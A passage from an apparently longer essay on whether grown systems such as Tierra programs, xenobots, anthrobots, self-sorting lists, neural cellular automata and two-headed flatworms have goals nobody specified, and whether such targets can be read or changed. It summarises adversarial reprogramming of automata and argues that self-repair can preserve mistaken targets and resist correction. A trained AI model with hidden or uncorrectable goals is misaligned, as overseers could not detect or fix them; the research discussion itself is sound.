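Tierra's rules don't set a target program, but they make some programs more likely to last than others. Very different programs can do well under these rules, including a 27-instruction cheat and a 61-instruction cooperator. A selection regime thus constrains outcomes without setting a target, which raises the question of whether it counts as a specification.

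One reason to say yes is that the difference between a regime and a fitness function can be a matter of where the programmer put the code. Taylor's 2018 framework describes the evaluation of any evolving organism in the same way:

(lifespan, offspring, mates) = E_L(p, c_a, c_b).

Here p is the organism's body and behaviour, c_a is its non-living surroundings, c_b is the other organisms around it, and L is the fixed laws of the system. E is the evaluation, which a programmer may add from outside or which may arise within the system. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, treats the difference between these two kinds of evaluation as one of degree. Changing Tierra's slicer power from 0 to 2 has much the same effect as adding a bonus for length to a written score. A person chose both, so it would be odd to call the bonus a specification and the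 slicer power a fact of nature.

The case against is that a specification must be possible to fail. If every program in a Tierra run dies out, Ray may be disappointed, but the run has not failed a specification. *The Control of Dynamical Systems by Evolved Constraints* (Taylor, 2002) makes this distinction. Its experiments used evolution to try to make a grid of cells match a stored pattern of letters, and the best attempt scored 84.8%. For a later version, Taylor planned to let patterns compete for survival on the same grid, with "no external specification of what makes a good phenotype" (a good body or behaviour), so there would be no target to score them against.

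The objection is correct for a regime that nobody set up with an outcome in mind, but people often do have one. Lenski and colleagues rewarded EQU because they wanted to see whether it would evolve, and Ofria culled fast mutants to keep copying speeds level. They used the regime to express a specification, which they could then meet or fail to meet. Ray's choice of slicer power likewise specified a direction for size when the aim was to select for large or small programs. People can also impose a standard afterwards by choosing among the results, as developers do when they decide which trained model to release.

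The parasites are different. Ray made them possible by letting programs run a neighbour's code, but whether a parasite lasted depended on c_b, the hosts around it, which had evolved during the run. If a defender of relocation counts these hosts as part of the specification, that part comes from inside the growing system, not from outside.

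## Can a grown system have goals that nobody specified?

Tierra's parasites lived off hosts that had evolved in the same run, so part of what determined whether they survived came from inside the system. In *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985), Susan Oyama, a psychologist and philosopher of biology, made a similar argument about the form of every organism. The best case for the dissolution view combines her argument with recent experiments on living cells and short computer programs, which some researchers interpret as evidence of goals that nobody supplied.

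### Form without a stored plan

Oyama objected to the idea that an organism's form exists somewhere before the organism develops. Biologists had long ago given up the idea of a tiny preformed person, but Oyama thought they had brought it back as a plan or program in the genes. A gene has no fixed meaning by itself. Its effect depends on which cell it is in, which signals reach that cell and what has happened there before. These conditions are products of earlier development, so the information that guides growth arises during growth.

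Developmental systems theory, the school of thought that grew up around this argument, treats the genome as one inherited resource among several. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) describes the theory as counting the egg cell, the surroundings and, in some species, culture among the others, and as giving none of them a privileged role. In some reptiles, for example, temperature determines whether an embryo becomes male or female, so changing the temperature can change the sex even when the genes stay the same. In other species, genes determine sex. The test for relocation therefore doesn't single out the genome.

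The information bound implies that whatever the genome lacks must come from the egg, the surroundings or chance, so Oyama's argument does not mean that form comes from nothing. The argument also leaves open what development aims at. In *Autonomy and Development*, Rama imagines a follower of Oyama saying that an organism's traits come "from nowhere" because the organism regulates its own development. Rama then asks what goal this regulation serves.

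Autonomous systems theory, which Rama discusses at length, offers an account of goals that needs no outside standard. A living body has to keep rebuilding the conditions for its own existence. The heart supplies blood to the muscles, including its own, and a heart that stops has failed at something the rest of the body depends on. Whether this counts as failure depends on how the body works now, whatever its history. This may be the most convincing example of a goal that nobody specified.

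But the theory explains maintenance better than growth. A caterpillar that only maintained its present organisation would never become a butterfly. Rama argues that development needs goals of its own, because an embryo has to reach an organisation it does not yet have. The goal of staying alive could arise without a specification, but it doesn't determine which of many possible living forms an embryo should become.

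### The genome as a compressed model

Mitchell and Cheney find developmental systems theory too vague about what the genome contributes. They also reject the blueprint, and they think the recipe is a better comparison but doesn't explain how the information got into the genome. Their alternative comes from machine learning, where an autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder E reduces an image x to a short list of numbers, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the image from that list. In the simplest version, training reduces

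L = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²,

the squared difference between the original and the copy. The list is too short to hold every pixel, so training on pictures of horses pushes the networks towards what horses have in common. Someone can then give the decoder a new list and get a horse that was in none of the pictures. A system that can do this is a generative model.

In Mitchell and Cheney's analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the short list, and the growing embryo is the decoder. The genome is too small to record the number, position and type of every cell. It also doesn't have to encode the physics of folding proteins or stretching membranes, which applies anyway. DNA directly encodes how strongly certain molecules bind to one another, and together these affinities make some courses of development much more likely than others. Mitchell and Cheney borrow a picture from the biologist Conrad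 Waddington, who in 1957 drew a developing cell as a ball rolling through a landscape of branching valleys. Ropes run from the underside of the landscape to a field of pegs, which stand for genes. Many ropes shape each valley, so cutting one usually changes little.

An autoencoder's loss compares each copy with an original, x, but natural selection has no original organism to compare with, so the analogy fails at a point that matters for specification. Some bodies leave more offspring than others, and the genomes that helped build them become more common. A genome can therefore come to hold a model of a cat without anyone having pictured a cat. Mitchell and Cheney see the genome as a historical record of the organism's form and how that form fits its environment. This amounts to a relocation view of organisms, in which the standard lies in the selection regime that acted on their ancestors.

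A follower of Oyama would point out that the egg also supplies proteins, as well as chemical packaging that determines which genes are accessible. Mitchell and Cheney reply that the parent's genome directed the making of both. But it did so inside a cell that had itself grown from an egg, so tracing the line back never leads to a genome working alone. Mitchell and Cheney accept that the genome and the egg could be treated together as the generative model, with the genome as its compressed part. Neither side thinks the genome contains a picture of the finished animal, so they disagree mainly about how special the genome's part is.

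Their account also allows for outcomes that selection never favoured. A landscape whose ropes produce useful valleys may also have other valleys that a cell enters only in unusual circumstances. Mitchell and Cheney give cancer as an example, and suggest that whole organisms might also have such hidden states. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* describes a less alarming case. The genome of the frog *Xenopus laevis* normally leads to a tadpole, but skin cells with the same genome form a swimming ball called a xenobot when they develop apart from the embryo.

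### What Levin claims

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who works on xenobots, writes in the blog post *Short thoughts on AI alignment* that even simple systems show goals and motivations that are not, in any conventional sense, in their algorithm or engineering design. On this view, engineers cannot count on setting these goals or predicting when they will appear, and a system's real mind consists of what it does "despite the design, not because of it". Levin adds that a language model's sentences might reveal nothing about whatever goals the whole system has.

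Levin proposes that builders let minds enter the physical world from a space of possible patterns more than they create them. Levin acknowledges that whether this space exists is highly controversial. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor (2026)*, a preprint that develops some of Levin's ideas, compares this with the mainstream explanation, in which goals of whole systems emerge from interactions among their parts. The experiments below bear on the more modest claim that unspecified goals exist, and none of them can distinguish between the two explanations.

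The answer depends largely on what counts as a goal. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) uses a minimal definition, a state that a system has some ability to reach despite obstacles. A heater with a thermostat has such a goal, because it brings the room back to 20 °C after someone opens a window. The heater also dries the air, but it doesn't work any harder when someone puts out a bowl of water, so dry air is a side effect, however regularly it occurs.

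This definition is close to that of an attractor, so unspecified goals in this weak sense are easy to find. To support the dissolution view, a goal should also be suitable for something, and no outside criterion should have produced it.

### Frog cells that gather other frog cells

Levin's best-known evidence comes from *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021). The researchers took stem cells from day-old frog embryos and left them in a mild salt solution, where they stuck together in balls of about 3,000 cells. Over several days, each ball grew cilia, tiny beating hairs that let it swim. The researchers then put 12 of these balls into a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new swimming balls over five days, and these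 could make piles in turn.

In four of five trials the process lasted one generation, and in the fifth it lasted two. The young were smaller and fewer each time, until they were too small to swim. Loose cells left alone formed no new balls at any density the researchers tried, so the parents were responsible. Nobody had altered the frogs' genes, and no known animal or plant reproduces like this. In a University of Vermont announcement, Levin said that the frog genome "gave no hint" of the cells' ability to do it.

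A defender of relocation will notice that some of the xenobots had shapes found by a search with a written objective. In the search, a computer simulated swarms of different shapes and scored each one by

f = s/p + g,

where g is the number of generations achieved, s is the size of the largest pile at the end, and p is the size a pile needs to become a new xenobot, here 108 simulated blocks. A swarm that produced no young and whose largest pile had 80 blocks would score 80/108, or about 0.74. The search often arrived at a C-shape with a narrow mouth, which trapped loose cells as it moved. The researchers carved this shape from real tissue and ran three trials, which lasted two, three and four generations, although a fungal infection had cut the shortest one off. The balls had averaged 1.2.

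The written score explains why these xenobots were C-shaped and kept copying themselves for longer. It can't explain the copying itself, because plain balls had already done that without a search. The young of C-shaped parents were also balls, so the specified shape did not pass to the next generation. The objection is stronger for other xenobots. In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Kriegman explains that the right shape was one that made an interesting behaviour, such as moving forwards, as likely as possible in simulation. A xenobot that moves forwards after such a search is doing what somebody asked for.

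The experimenters also kept the copying going by supplying fresh loose cells, moving the young to a new dish and, from the second generation on, picking the 12 largest as the next parents. That made size a selection criterion, though this selection cannot have caused the first generation of copies.

Evolution is the other obvious outside source. Frog embryos had sticky cells and beating cilia long before anyone made a xenobot, and selection among their ancestors presumably helped to shape both. Levin's best reply is that selection for cilia is not selection for gathering loose cells into copies. That is fair. In Mitchell and Cheney's landscape, the valleys that selection favoured can bring others with them, so evolution can explain the cells' abilities without having specified this use of them.

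It is harder to say whether copying is a goal at all. Earlier xenobots had gathered inert particles, and Kriegman and colleagues describe that gathering as "a side effect of their movement". Their simulation also suggests that making piles need not be a goal. It replaced the cilia with pushes on the surface of each body, in random directions for the young. As they describe it, the simulated bodies could not sense a pile, but they still made piles. The researchers attribute even the round shape to surface tension. Carved xenobots healed within an hour and then kept their carved shape for the rest of their lives, so they were not trying to become round again.

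To test whether copying is a goal, someone could scatter the half-finished piles, or put an obstacle in front of them, and see whether the xenobots changed their behaviour. Animals pass tests like this. Zhang and colleagues mention that when experimenters scrambled tadpoles' facial features, the features moved to the right places as the tadpoles became frogs. This is clearly correction, but countless generations of selection would also lead us to expect a normal frog's face. The xenobots' copying is new, but nobody has shown that they correct for disruptions to it.

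### Human cells on damaged nerve tissue

Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, tried something similar with adult human airway cells. Each of their "anthrobots" starts as a single cell and grows over two weeks in a gel into a small ball with its cilia on the inside, where they can't propel it. The researchers then dissolve the gel and move the balls into liquid in a dish they hardly stick to. Within about a week, many of them have cilia on the outside. About half of 2,281 balls never moved, but the others swam in circles, straight lines or less regular paths, or only wriggled.

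The researchers then grew a thin sheet of human nerve cells and scratched a gap in it. They let several anthrobots fuse into a larger clump and placed it across the gap, touching both sides. They repeated this ten times. Five clumps stayed attached to both sides for three days, and nerve tissue grew across the gap under all five. The new tissue was about as dense as the undamaged sheet and much denser than the rest of the scratch. A piece of agarose, a jelly made from seaweed, produced no repair in four days, so weight and contact alone were apparently not enough.

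This result is striking because windpipe cells do not normally mend nerves, and nobody bred these cells for it or scored them on it. But the researchers put the anthrobots across the wound after deciding to look for signs of repair. The anthrobots did not find the wound or arrange themselves there. It was the nerve cells that grew, and Gumuskaya and colleagues do not yet know what about the anthrobots prompted the growth. The anthrobots might simply release a substance that encourages it, as many living cells do. A clump of ordinary airway cells, or of dead anthrobots, would be a more informative comparison than agarose.

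The perfect score also excludes the clumps that did not stay attached. Nerve tissue growing up to a clump might help hold it in place, in which case the repair would partly explain why it stayed attached. A reader could rule this out only if all ten trials counted.

Other laboratories have partly confirmed the anthrobots' anatomy. Gumuskaya and colleagues describe three other recent methods for growing balls of human airway cells with cilia on the outside, though that research was on the lung and didn't test for nerve repair. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* cites further papers on such living machines, from 2025 and 2026, as evidence that the machines can adopt entirely new goals, but it doesn't describe a test that would distinguish those goals from side effects.

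### Numbers that sort themselves

Cells are complicated, and a critic can always suspect an undiscovered mechanism. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose a system with nowhere to hide one. Computer science students learn several methods of putting a list of numbers in order, and in each of them one program moves all the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead made every number a "cell" that follows a rule of its own. They wrote three versions:

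- A bubble cell compares itself with its neighbours. It swaps with the left one if that number is larger, or with the right one if that number is smaller.
- An insertion cell sees everything to its left. If all of that is in order, it swaps with its left neighbour when that number is larger.
- A selection cell tries for the leftmost place. It swaps with the cell there if that number is larger, and otherwise tries the next place along.

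Lists of 100 such cells do sort themselves. To see how they coped with damage, the researchers froze some of the cells so that they could not move when their rule said they should. The self-sorting lists ended up with fewer numbers out of order than the traditional programs did. They sometimes also became less orderly for a while before improving, which Zhang and colleagues call delayed gratification. They compare it to a person who walks away from a goal to get round a wall, which a magnet pulled towards another magnet can't do. Their measure is

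D = (later gain in order − earlier loss) / earlier loss,

so a list that loses 4 points of order and then gains 5 scores 0.25. With bubble cells, the average rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. With insertion cells it rose from 1.10 to 1.19, and with selection cells there was no clear trend.

The rise with damage is evidence against random wandering. But no cell ever calculates how orderly the list is, so no cell can decide to sacrifice some order now for more later. In the researchers' example, a frozen cell keeps the number 3 out of third place, so it takes fourth, which makes the list less orderly until other numbers have swapped. This detour follows from the rule for the next move. Zhang and colleagues point out that the cells never check whether a move has worked. As with the lizard that healed without damage training, nobody planned the ability to take detours, but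 it helps produce a sorted list, which is what the rules were for.

The result closest to Levin's claim comes from lists that mix two kinds of cell. The researchers assigned the kinds at random, and no cell could detect its own kind or its neighbour's. They measured the share of cells next to one of their own kind. It began at 0.5, rose during sorting, and returned to 0.5 at the end because the final order depends only on the numbers. As a control, they ran lists whose two kinds had different names but identical rules.

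| Mixture | Peak with identical rules | Peak with different rules | Progress at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 | 42% |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 | 21% |
| Selection and insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 | 19% |

The controls also peak above 0.5, presumably because a peak is the highest value in a fluctuating run. The extra clustering relative to the controls is between 0.04 and 0.12, which is statistically clear over 100 runs but smaller than the rise from 0.5.

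Zhang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that cells of the same kind cluster because they move at similar speeds. A list of selection cells takes about 1,100 swaps to sort itself, while lists of bubble and insertion cells take about 2,450 and 2,480, so selection cells may reach their places sooner. Similarly, if fast and slow runners start a race in mixed order, after a mile most of them will be beside someone of similar speed without having tried to be. The researchers tested this with lists that contained each number from 1 to 10 ten times, so that cells of one kind could stay together without disrupting the order. The clusters lasted to the end in the two mixtures that included selection cells. In the mixture of bubble and insertion cells, which are about equally fast, clustering peaked early.

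The researchers nevertheless suggest that clustering may have a target value, such as 0.69. An average of 0.69 is not enough to show this, since the air in a heated room also has an average dryness, even though the thermostat controls only temperature. A better test would be to break up the clusters and see whether they form again. With bubble and insertion cells, they wouldn't always do so. These cells swap only when two numbers are in the wrong order, so if someone rearranged the kinds of cell among equal numbers in a sorted list, no cell would move. Sorting, the goal the programmers wrote, passes the same test because a number moved out of place goes back.

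A less famous experiment in the same study may be better evidence for Levin. The researchers mixed cells that sorted upwards with cells that sorted downwards. Starting from about 50% in order, three such mixtures settled at roughly 43%, 74% and 38%. Nobody had chosen these values, and the arrangement stayed stable even though individual cells could still move. If such a list returned to the same percentage after a disturbance, it would have a goal in the minimal sense, one that was in neither group's rules and was no use for putting the numbers in order.

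The study's code is public, but independent replications are hard to find. The podcaster Brett Hall criticised the work in *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3* (2026). In a forum post inspired by that episode, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim argues that a list of independent cells is an agent-based model, not the familiar algorithm, and that people have known since Conway's Game of Life that simple local rules can produce unexpected patterns. This weakens the claim that something in well-known algorithms had gone unnoticed for decades. But the clustering still occurs, and Zhang and colleagues say openly that they changed the algorithms. They also write that there is "no magic" and that everything the cells do follows from the rules in some way, but that people who knew the rules had not predicted the clustering. That is a good reason to run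 experiments, but it doesn't show that the clustering is a goal.

### If Levin is right

Better experiments could still prove Levin right. If xenobots rebuilt scattered piles, and researchers could rule out both a written score and ancestral selection for that behavior, goals would have some source besides written objectives and selection regimes. Relocation would then be false as a general rule.

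The way to show that a goal does not come from the specification is to change the specification and find that the goal stays the same. But engineers also change the specification to correct a system that does the wrong thing, so they would not be able to correct Levin's kind of goal that way.

A goal that nobody specified might be good. Levin is encouraged that the first major new ability to appear in anthrobots was a form of healing, but adds that nobody can guarantee the others will be positive, especially in systems less like living things. Even in living things, cells can settle into a state that nobody chose and that kills the body they belong to, as happens in cancer.

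If engineers kept only the systems whose goals they liked, they would again be selecting by a criterion, and the selection would cover only the behaviours they had thought to test. Zhang and colleagues studied a system that consists of a list of 100 numbers. They looked for one unplanned behaviour, clustering, and say there may be others they do not yet know how to look for.

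## Can the target be found or changed after growth?

Someone given a trained lizard automaton without its training notes can still copy every number in its rule, stop it at any step and start it again. This makes small automata a good test of the concealment view. If the target is hard to find even in them, it will probably be harder to find in larger systems. Trying to change the target can also help locate it, because whatever has to change for the new outcome to last is a good candidate for where the target is stored.

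### Foreign cells

Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, tried to make two trained automata do something they were not trained for. The first, described in *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (2020), recognises handwritten digits. Living cells fill the shape of a digit, and each has to output which digit it belongs to, though it receives information only from its neighbours. Each cell holds the fixed brightness of its own pixel, nine numbers for communication and ten for its answer. During training, the researchers replaced the digit partway through a run. They erased the cells outside the new shape, added cells where it needed them and kept the rest. The remaining cells all had the wrong answer, so the rule had to learn to revise answers as well as reach them.

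Randazzo and colleagues froze this rule and trained a second one for a few foreign cells scattered among the original ones. The foreign cells had to make the whole shape output "8", whatever digit it was. They could affect the original cells' states but not their rule. Training took as few as 2,000 steps, about a hundredth of what the original automaton had needed. The researchers trained with 10% foreign cells, but afterwards 1% was often enough. When they removed the foreign cells after 200 steps, most of the digits returned to the correct output, but some stayed wrong.

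The lizard was much harder to change. The researchers made about 10% of its cells foreign, with none in the tail, and trained them to remove the tail. In six runs with the foreign cells in different places, sometimes the tail disappeared, sometimes it only shrank, and sometimes the whole pattern became unstable. Trying to turn the lizard red failed completely with 10% foreign cells. With 60%, it worked for a while, and when the researchers hid the foreign cells at step 500, a handful of the original cells were red too. The lizard's rule can therefore produce a colour that its target image doesn't contain.

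Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training. If a 1 becomes a 7, the cells in the lower stroke may see no change near them, so they have to rely on signals from far away. The lizard's cells never had to turn into anything else. This is plausible, but changing an answer is also presumably easier than removing a tail. A fairer comparison would use the automata that Spitznagel and Keuper trained to switch from one emoji to another. The researchers suspect that automata trained on several pictures would be easier to sway than the lizard.

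### One matrix for every cell

In the second method, Randazzo and colleagues multiplied the 16 numbers in every living cell by the same 16 × 16 matrix, A, at every step. This required no foreign cells and no change to the rule. The matrix can weaken or strengthen particular combinations of the numbers. If it multiplies one combination by 0.9 at each step and the cell does nothing to restore it, less than 1% is left after 50 steps. Training started from the identity matrix, I, which changes nothing, and adjusted A until the automaton produced an altered picture. A is symmetric, so it has only 136 independent entries, far fewer than the rule's adjustable numbers.

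This worked for a tailless lizard, a red one, a blue one and lizards with missing legs. The matrix for a headless lizard was the least successful because it also removed other details, such as the white on the lizard's back. The researchers suspect that it suppressed something in the cells' states that the head and the white colouring shared. If so, the automaton doesn't divide the lizard into quite the same parts as an observer would.

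They could also vary the strength of a change:

A_k = kA + (1 − k)I.

The matrix has its full effect at k = 1 and none at k = 0. As k went from 1 to 0, the tail became more complete. When k was slightly negative, the lizard grew a longer tail than the one in the stored image, and when k was more negative, it grew without limit. Applying the tailless and legless changes together almost produced a lizard with neither, though it drifted up or down the grid.

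When the researchers stopped applying the matrix at step 500, the lizard grew a tail. When they applied the matrix again at step 1,000, the lizard changed again. In these runs, the matrix had been acting since the seed, so the lizard had never had a tail before step 500, and its cells could not have kept a record of one. The information about the tail must have been in the rule. This fits the theorem that a robust rule contains a recogniser for its pattern.

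Applying a matrix at every step amounts to a temporary change of rule. If it acts after each ordinary update, a cell follows

x_i(t+1) = A · ( x_i(t) + m_i(t) · f_θ(p_i(t)) ),

which still uses only the cell's own state and its neighbours' states. Under this combined rule the tailless lizard is stable, and taking A away restores the old rule and the old picture. None of the altered pictures lasted after the matrix stopped. But the researchers hadn't trained any matrix to leave a lasting change, so one may still be possible, as the second mode of behaviour that Kvalsund and Stovold found suggests.

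Editing the rule itself is a simpler way to make a lasting change. Hartl and colleagues trained 320 numbers, equal to 2.6% of the network's parameters, that changed a fish's width when added to its rule, and another 320 that changed its height. They then added the same numbers to the rules for a lizard and a fire extinguisher, which shared the fish's frozen network, and both pictures also changed size. Most of each picture's internal detail survived.

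### Reading the picture from the rule

Hartl and colleagues also used their 25,000 trained sets of adjustments, one for each emoji drawing, to test whether what a rule will grow can be predicted from its numbers. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a collection of number lists varies most. A rule's position along the first direction correlated with the width of its picture at −0.71, and its position along the second correlated with the height at −0.73. The first correlation accounts for about half of the variation in width, so someone could roughly estimate an emoji's width from the rule's numbers without growing it.

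The researchers also compared the average adjustments for one publisher's emoji, which have thick black outlines, with the average for all the others. Adding the difference to other rules gave their pictures black outlines but also made the pictures smaller. This is progress in reading a grown rule, but accurately reproducing the behaviour of a single automaton took thousands of components, so someone can tell from a few summary numbers that a picture is wide and outlined, but not that it is a cowboy hat.

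The method also relies on all the rules sharing one frozen network. Two automata that someone trains separately may behave identically but have their internal units in a different order. With the 96 middle-layer units in this network, there are

96! ≈ 10^150

possible orders, all of which give the same behaviour. Hartl and colleagues therefore expect separately trained automata to have incompatible weights. A person who has just one unfamiliar automaton, and nothing to compare it with, will learn more by letting it grow.

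### What information flow shows during repair

Another way to look inside is to measure how cells affect one another while the automaton heals. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* does this with transfer entropy, which measures how much one cell's present state helps to predict a neighbour's next state once the neighbour's own present state is known:

TE(X→Y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) log [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ].

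Here x and y are the current states of the two cells, and y′ is the second cell's next state. If knowing x doesn't improve the prediction of y′, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the transfer entropy is 0.

The researchers trained eight lizard automata and erased a circle with a 5-pixel radius from each every 500 steps, 100 times in all. They looked at the first 20 steps after each wound. In an undamaged lizard, the net flow mostly ran outwards from a few small regions where the cells' states fluctuated most. After damage, it ran inwards near the wound and outwards farther away. The researchers interpret the inward flow as correction and the outward flow as the spread of the disturbance.

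These are measurements of prediction, and the researchers do not treat them as proof that one cell causes another to change. Neighbouring cells perceive overlapping parts of the grid, so something that affects both can make one look like the cause of the other. A second experiment gives better evidence about causes, and it shows that repair depends on cells far from the wound. The researchers drew a circle around the wound and blocked every small update outside it (any that changed a cell's numbers by an average of 0.01 or less). Recovery was significantly worse until the circle's radius reached 14 pixels, when it contained about 74% of the living cells. The experiment used only eight automata, so the lack of a significant difference at that radius doesn't prove that the other 26% contribute nothing.

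These measurements describe the activity that maintains the target, but they don't identify it. Repeating the analysis with a butterfly, a fish and a T-Rex gave the same general pattern of inward flow near the wound and outward flow beyond it. An observer could use the flow to locate the wound, but the pattern would look much the same whichever animal the automaton was rebuilding. The outline of the living cells does show which animal it is, though that is visible without measuring information flow.

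Internal measurements can sometimes reveal traces of a missing structure. In *Aging as a Loss of Goal‐Directedness*, Pio‐Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2025) evolved automata to grow patterns such as a smiley face, but not to maintain them. The patterns later lost some of their "organs". Spatial information about the lost organs remained in the surrounding tissue, and the researchers could restore the organs by combining it with further information about the affected cells. However, they already knew what the complete face looked like, which makes a trace much easier to recognise.

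### Flatworms that regrow two heads

The lizard's target is in its rule, but a system can also store information about its target in its cells' states. *EngramNCA* (Guichard, Reimers and colleagues, 2025) describes an automaton whose cells have a private memory as well as visible states. The seed's private memory contains a code for the shape to grow, and a second automaton can change the private memory without changing the visible states. Two grids could therefore look the same and follow the same rules but have different instructions in their private memory.

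Something similar seems to happen in planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms and kept the middle pieces in octanol for three days. Octanol blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange charged particles, and it leaves the worms' tissues within a day after treatment ends. Three weeks after the cutting, 25% of the pieces had grown into worms with a head at each end, and 72% looked normal. The remaining 3% or so had no eyes and an irregular shape.

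The researchers then cut the worms again in plain water. All 100 two-headed worms they cut grew two heads again, and kept doing so over further rounds of cutting. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, a 2016 review, had already described this persistence. Surprisingly, the octanol had also affected worms that looked normal. When Durant and colleagues cut 155 of these, 23% grew two heads, while untreated worms always grow one. When they cut the worms from this group that again looked normal, about the same proportion grew two heads.

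The octanol had not changed the worms' genes, so the researchers looked for another difference between the altered and untreated worms. The marker genes they checked for head and tail tissue were active in the usual places, and dividing stem cells had the usual distribution. The researchers did find a difference in the voltage that every cell has across its outer membrane. A dye that responds to this voltage normally shows a clear contrast between head and tail, but in altered worms that later grew two heads, the tail's voltage was more like a head's.

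This comes close to reading a hidden target from the inside, but the researchers took these measurements specifically from worms that went on to grow two heads. The comparison can't show how many normally regrowing worms had the same electrical pattern, so it can't establish how reliably the pattern would predict two heads. The dye also shows only the outermost few layers of cells.

Changing the voltage gave stronger evidence. Durant and colleagues cut 102 two-headed worms and treated them with a drug that blocks an ion pump and makes the voltage inside the cells more negative. About 34% grew back with one head, and kept doing so through at least four more rounds of cutting. Two-headed worms treated only with the solvent stayed two-headed. Among altered worms that looked normal, the same drug reduced the proportion that grew two heads to 1%.

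*Bioelectric networks* describes the number of heads as a setting in an electrical circuit, with a default of one that experimenters can rewrite to two. The comparison is useful, but the setting isn't a plan of a head. The voltage pattern seems to select an outcome that other parts of the system can build, like the label that makes Sakour's automaton grow a seven. It also isn't the only control, since *Does regeneration recapitulate phylogeny?* reports that silencing a gene called β-catenin can produce worms with heads all the way round. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that brief exposure to octanol made some worms of another flatworm species regrow heads shaped like those of other species, again without a change to the genome.

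The two-headed worm is hard for the relocation view to explain. Octanol contains no instruction about heads, so it changed the outcome without specifying the new one. Selection can explain why flatworms can build heads, but it can't easily explain a preference for two, because, as *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* points out, a two-headed body was not in the worms' evolutionary "training set". The worms therefore seem to have a lasting target that nobody specified. This supports only half of the dissolution view, which also requires the unspecified target to be suitable.

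### Three kinds of evidence about a target

Someone who wants to know a grown system's target can read it from the system's internals, infer it from what the system rebuilds after damage, or look it up in the training record. These methods can give different answers.

For the lizard, recovery is by far the easiest. Cut off the tail, wait, and the tail comes back, so the target includes a tail. With the altered flatworms, one such test would usually mislead. A worm that looks normal and regrows one head has passed, but 77% of the altered worms pass too. If every cut is independent and has the same odds, the chance that an altered worm passes n tests in a row is

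0.77^n.

This is still 27% after five cuts and falls below 5% only after twelve. A tester who cut each worm once would conclude that most of the altered worms were fine.

Recovery tests also cover only the kinds of damage that somebody tries. *Learning spatio-temporal patterns with Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) describes a search for small changes to the starting state of an automaton that grows a rooster. Some starting states looked almost the same as the correct one but destroyed the finished pattern. Others were very different and still produced the rooster at step 96, although it was less stable afterwards. An automaton that recovers from large wounds can therefore still fail after a change that a person would hardly notice.

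The training record shows what the trainers rewarded. For the lizard, it contains the stored image, which is more precise than anything an observer could infer from the weights. The record also has to include the training schedule. But it can't show that training succeeded, or what happened to the system later. Someone who knew only an altered flatworm's genome and evolutionary history would expect one head, and would have no reason to suspect otherwise unless a note said that the worm had spent three days in octanol.

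Reading the internals could in principle solve both problems, because it would show what the system will do in situations nobody has tried. So far, however, this method works least well. Hartl and colleagues could estimate a picture's width, and Durant and colleagues found a voltage difference in worms whose outcome they knew. Both groups learned what to look for by comparing internals with outcomes they could already see.

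The concealment view therefore holds more strongly for the altered worm than for the lizard. The lizard's target is hard to read from the automaton's rule but obvious once the automaton runs. The worm's target doesn't show in its genome or anatomy, and often doesn't show in its next recovery either.

### Repair also protects mistakes

Self-repair is a strength if the target is right, but if the target contains a mistake, self-repair preserves it. The rule for a mistyped line pattern repairs the wrong line. Likewise, if the stored image in a lizard automaton trained with damage had a stray green dot beside the head, the automaton would put the dot back whenever somebody erased it.

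Let F be the rule, y the picture it maintains, and B the set of states from which F returns to y. Erasing the dot by hand changes the current state from x to x′. If x′ is in B, the automaton returns to y and the dot reappears. A lasting correction has to replace F or move the state out of B. Hartl and colleagues changed the rule. Octanol seems to have moved the flatworms' state out of B, though the experimenters could not control which worms it would affect.

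*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* suggests that training with damage widens the set B. With a wider B, the automaton recovers from more accidents but also undoes more corrections made by hand.

A repair process can work without distinguishing a right target from a wrong one. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) describes automata trained to preserve a single stored value, either +1 or −1, against noise. The training loss measures the distance to whichever value was stored, so the automata learn to protect both. If someone stores −1 by mistake, a good automaton will still preserve it.

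Living things do this too. According to *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a deer that injures an antler may grow an extra point at the same place in later years, after the injured antler has fallen off. The two-headed flatworms rebuilt their second head every time, as reliably as normal worms rebuild their only head.

Self-repair is a serious obstacle to changing the target only when people can reach the system's current state but not whatever holds its target, or when they don't know where the target is. The lizard's repair acts on its cells and doesn't protect the file that contains its rule, so anyone with access to that file can remove the dot from the image and train again. Researchers found a treatment for the two-headed flatworms, but about two-thirds of the worms did not return to normal.

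Making a system easier to correct can also make it easier to mislead. The digit automaton had learned to change its answer when the evidence changed, and a few foreign cells could often make it give the wrong one. The lizard resisted foreign cells much better, and would presumably resist cells meant to correct it just as much. *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata* (2022) offers a compromise by training the rule together with an encoder that adds a code for the wanted goal to the cells' states. An operator, or anyone else able to alter the code, can then change the goal while the system is running, without retraining the rule.

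## Where is the specification of a trained language model?

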